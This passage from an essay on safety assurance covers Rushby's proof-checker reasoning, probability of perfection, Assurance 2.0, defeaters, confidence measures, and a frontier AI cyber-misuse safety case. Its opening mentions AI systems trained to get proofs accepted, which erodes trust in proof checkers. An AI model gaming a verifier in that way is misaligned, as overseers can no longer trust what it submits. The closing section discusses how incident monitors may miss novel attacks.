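The figure for the proof checker needs revising as well. Rushby supported it by noting that, to his knowledge, no false claim from a major verification system had ever "escaped" into use. This was reasonable in 2009, when the people submitting proofs were trying to write valid ones. Since the kernel faults of 2026, an assessor who receives a proof from a stranger, or from an AI trained to get proofs accepted, cannot infer much from how these systems performed with honest users.

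*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using another kind of evidence, the operating records of earlier, similar systems. As a rough illustration, suppose 50 comparable controllers have all run for their whole lives without a failure, and the assessor began with no view about what share of such controllers are perfect. By a standard rule of probability, the chance that the next one fails during its life is 1 in 52. Reducing that chance to 1 in 10,000 would take almost 10,000 failure-free controllers, and someone would have to decide which ones count as comparable.

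The system's operating record is also useful evidence, but mainly against faults that cause frequent failures. Suppose an assessor thinks a controller is equally likely to be perfect or to have a fault that causes one failure in 1,000 uses. After 5,000 uses without a failure, her probability that it has the fault drops from 50% to about 0.7%. If the fault would cause only one failure in a million uses, the same record lowers her probability only to 49.9%. Proof is most valuable for faults that rarely cause failures, because a valid derivation covers rare cases as well as common ones.

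If a test reveals a failure in a channel that was supposed to be perfect, the claim of perfection no longer holds. Littlewood and Rushby say the developers must then replace the entire channel, although they may repair faults they find at earlier stages.

### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby think that many safety cases are too loose. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they propose a stricter method, in which people accept a claim when the argument for it is valid, the evidence is strong enough and no remaining credible objection would change the conclusion.

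Each step of the argument should be deductive, so that the smaller claims guarantee the larger one. Engineers often write "we dealt with hazards 1, 2 and 3, so the system is safe", which follows only if there are no other hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby would add "these are all the hazards" as a separate claim and ask for evidence, so that readers can see when that evidence is missing.

The evidence has to distinguish the claim from its negation. Suppose the tank's owner has filled it from empty 1,000 times, in full 5-litre steps, without a spill. She offers this as evidence for claim 2, that the sensor reads at most 4 litres low. But a sensor that reads 6 litres low would also have caused no spills, because filling in 5-litre steps never brings the tank to a level such as 97 litres, where the error would cause one.

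Bloomfield and Rushby recommend measures that expose this, including one by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim. If e is the evidence and c the claim, its value is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing e if c is true. If the only alternative is a sensor that reads 6 litres low, the 1,000 fills have probability 1 either way, so their weight is 0. An owner who was 95% sure of her sensor beforehand is still 95% sure afterwards, which sounds good but owes nothing to the tests. A comparison with a measuring stick might give a satisfactory result with probability 0.99 if the claim is true and 0.01 if it is false, for a weight of 0.98. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough grades such as "low" and "high" to invented decimals.

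### Defeaters and the stopped clock

A *defeater* is a reason that would, if true, undermine a step of the case. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason the evidence fails to support the claim, and a *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search for defeaters as thoroughly as they search for hazards, and to record how they answered each one. Developers must examine and consciously accept any doubt they cannot remove. A belief that survives this process is *indefeasible*.

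The term comes from a debate about knowledge, which philosophers long defined as justified true belief. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby retells a counterexample from Bertrand Russell. Alice sees a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that is the time. It is, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago, so her belief is justified but true only by luck. Edmund Gettier published further examples in 1963, and Rushby observes that they all combine bad luck with good luck.

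The tank's owner could be in Alice's position. Suppose she relies on an inspection report that describes a different sensor because of a mix-up, but her own sensor happens to be accurate. Everything in her safety case is true and the tank never overflows, but she does not know that it won't overflow. She would have found the defeater, "the report is about another sensor", by comparing serial numbers.

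The philosophers' standard is too strict for engineers to apply. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* describes defeaters outside a person's perspective, which can prevent her justified true belief from being knowledge even if she has no way of noticing them. If a belief in safety had to be free of all such defeaters, it could pass only if it were true, since a future overflow would itself be a defeater. Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, accepts that full knowledge would take omniscience and asks for well-justified belief instead. Assessors can therefore apply the engineering standard carefully, call a case indefeasible and still be wrong.

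Some defeaters for the tank's case, with answers, might be these:

| Defeater | Kind | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector tested a different sensor | Undercutting | Matching serial numbers, or a new test on the roof |
| The sensor drifts as it ages | Undercutting | Yearly checks, and a replacement before the error reaches 4 litres |
| The pump delivered 6 litres in one test | Rebutting | A smaller pump, or a new proof for a controller that stops it at readings above 90 |
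| The board's integers are too short for the program's arithmetic | Undercutting | A proof that uses the board's integers, and a test on the board |
| The theorem's assumptions contradict each other | Undercutting | One written-out run that meets them all |
| The proof checker has a fault | Undercutting | Acceptance of the same proof by several current kernels |
| The tank has no lid, so rain gets in | Rebutting | A lid, and an inspection after the next storm |
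| An identical tank overflowed last year | Rebutting | The cause of that overflow, and evidence that it is absent here |

Only three of the eight answers involve a derivation. The owner also has no proof that the list is complete. Gohar and Hunter found that people search for defeaters without much structure, so *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters from real cases into seven broad categories. Such a checklist helps with familiar problems. For unfamiliar ones, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to write a *countercase*, which argues that the system is unsafe and needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

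### Degrees of confidence and false precision

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) treat the argument of a safety case as a logical proof and ask whether it is sound, which is a yes-or-no question. This part of their method fits Kang and Kim's view that assurance has no degrees. But Bloomfield and Rushby judge confidence separately, from several points of view, and deny that a single number can express it. Judging confidence separately is closer to what an owner needs, since two tanks with the same valid derivation can have sensors of very different quality. Even the yes-or-no verdict involves a matter of degree, because someone has to decide how strong the evidence for each claim must be.

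Attempts to calculate confidence have a poor record. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed methods, most of which used networks of probabilities or a related theory of evidence. They slightly changed the examples each method's inventors had chosen and found that all 12 methods could give implausible results.

The simplest calculation can also mislead. For a deductive argument with independent claims, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the confidence in each. If the tank's owner is 99% confident in each of her five claims, she gets 95% for the whole case. If she then examines the tank more carefully, divides each claim into four and gives every part 99%, the result drops to 82%, although she has learned nothing bad about the tank. She should have given each part about 99.75%, but few people can tell that from 99% by introspection. *Quantifying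 Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a new method that accounts for how far claims depend on each other. This may improve the calculation, but the result still can't be more accurate than the judgements that go into it.

Counting defeaters is no better as a measure of confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases? (2024)* describes a proposal to write confidence as x|y, where people have identified y defeaters and resolved x of them. A case scored 9|10 may still have a fatal problem. Its developers could raise the score to 99|100 by adding and resolving 90 trivial defeaters without fixing that problem.

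*Defeater Cards (2026)* warns that people can manipulate confidence measures to create an illusion of rigour. It recommends recording, for every defeater, the reasons for including or dismissing it, the assumptions behind those reasons and how much damage the defeater could do. Unlike a score, this record lets a reader see, for example, that someone dismissed "the sensor drifts" on the manufacturer's word, and disagree with that decision.

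### A case about cyber misuse of AI

Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0 partly because they had seen how hard it was to apply traditional safety cases to autonomous systems that rely on machine learning. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases (2025)* applies the method to part of a safety case for the claim that people will not be able to misuse an advanced AI model for cyber attacks. One of the claims in the case is that incident monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within one day.

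The evidence for this claim has a defeater. Under Assurance 2.0, the developers must defeat it, change the system or the case to deal with it, or accept it as a *residual doubt*. For illustration, the paper assumes that the doubt is minor because monitoring would detect the attacks, though sometimes too late. It follows Bloomfield and Rushby's rule of ignoring minor residual doubts when weighing evidence. It reports that they give no threshold for how much weight is enough, so practitioners have to choose one for each system and decision.

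Ignoring the doubt seems wrong here, because if monitoring sometimes takes three days, the claim that it detects all attacks within one day is false. Bloomfield and Rushby deal with a similar problem better in their 2020 paper. In their example, an analyst claims that a system "passed N tests", then realises that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if the failures in between don't count. She replaces the claim with "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". The AI developers could likewise claim detection within three days, and then check whether the rest of the argument still works, which it doesn't if an attacker can do serious damage in two days.

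The word "all" is harder to fix. Novel attacks differ from those the developers have tested, so a monitor that would miss them may do almost as well against known attacks as one that would catch them. Success against known attacks is then weak evidence that the monitor would catch novel ones. A derivation could cover every attack, but only within a model of what attackers can do, and critics of Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can write such a world model. The developers could instead claim that monitoring detects a stated share of attacks by an independent team whose methods they did not know in advance. Evidence can support that claim, but the rest of the safety case would then have to show that the harm from missed attacks is tolerable.
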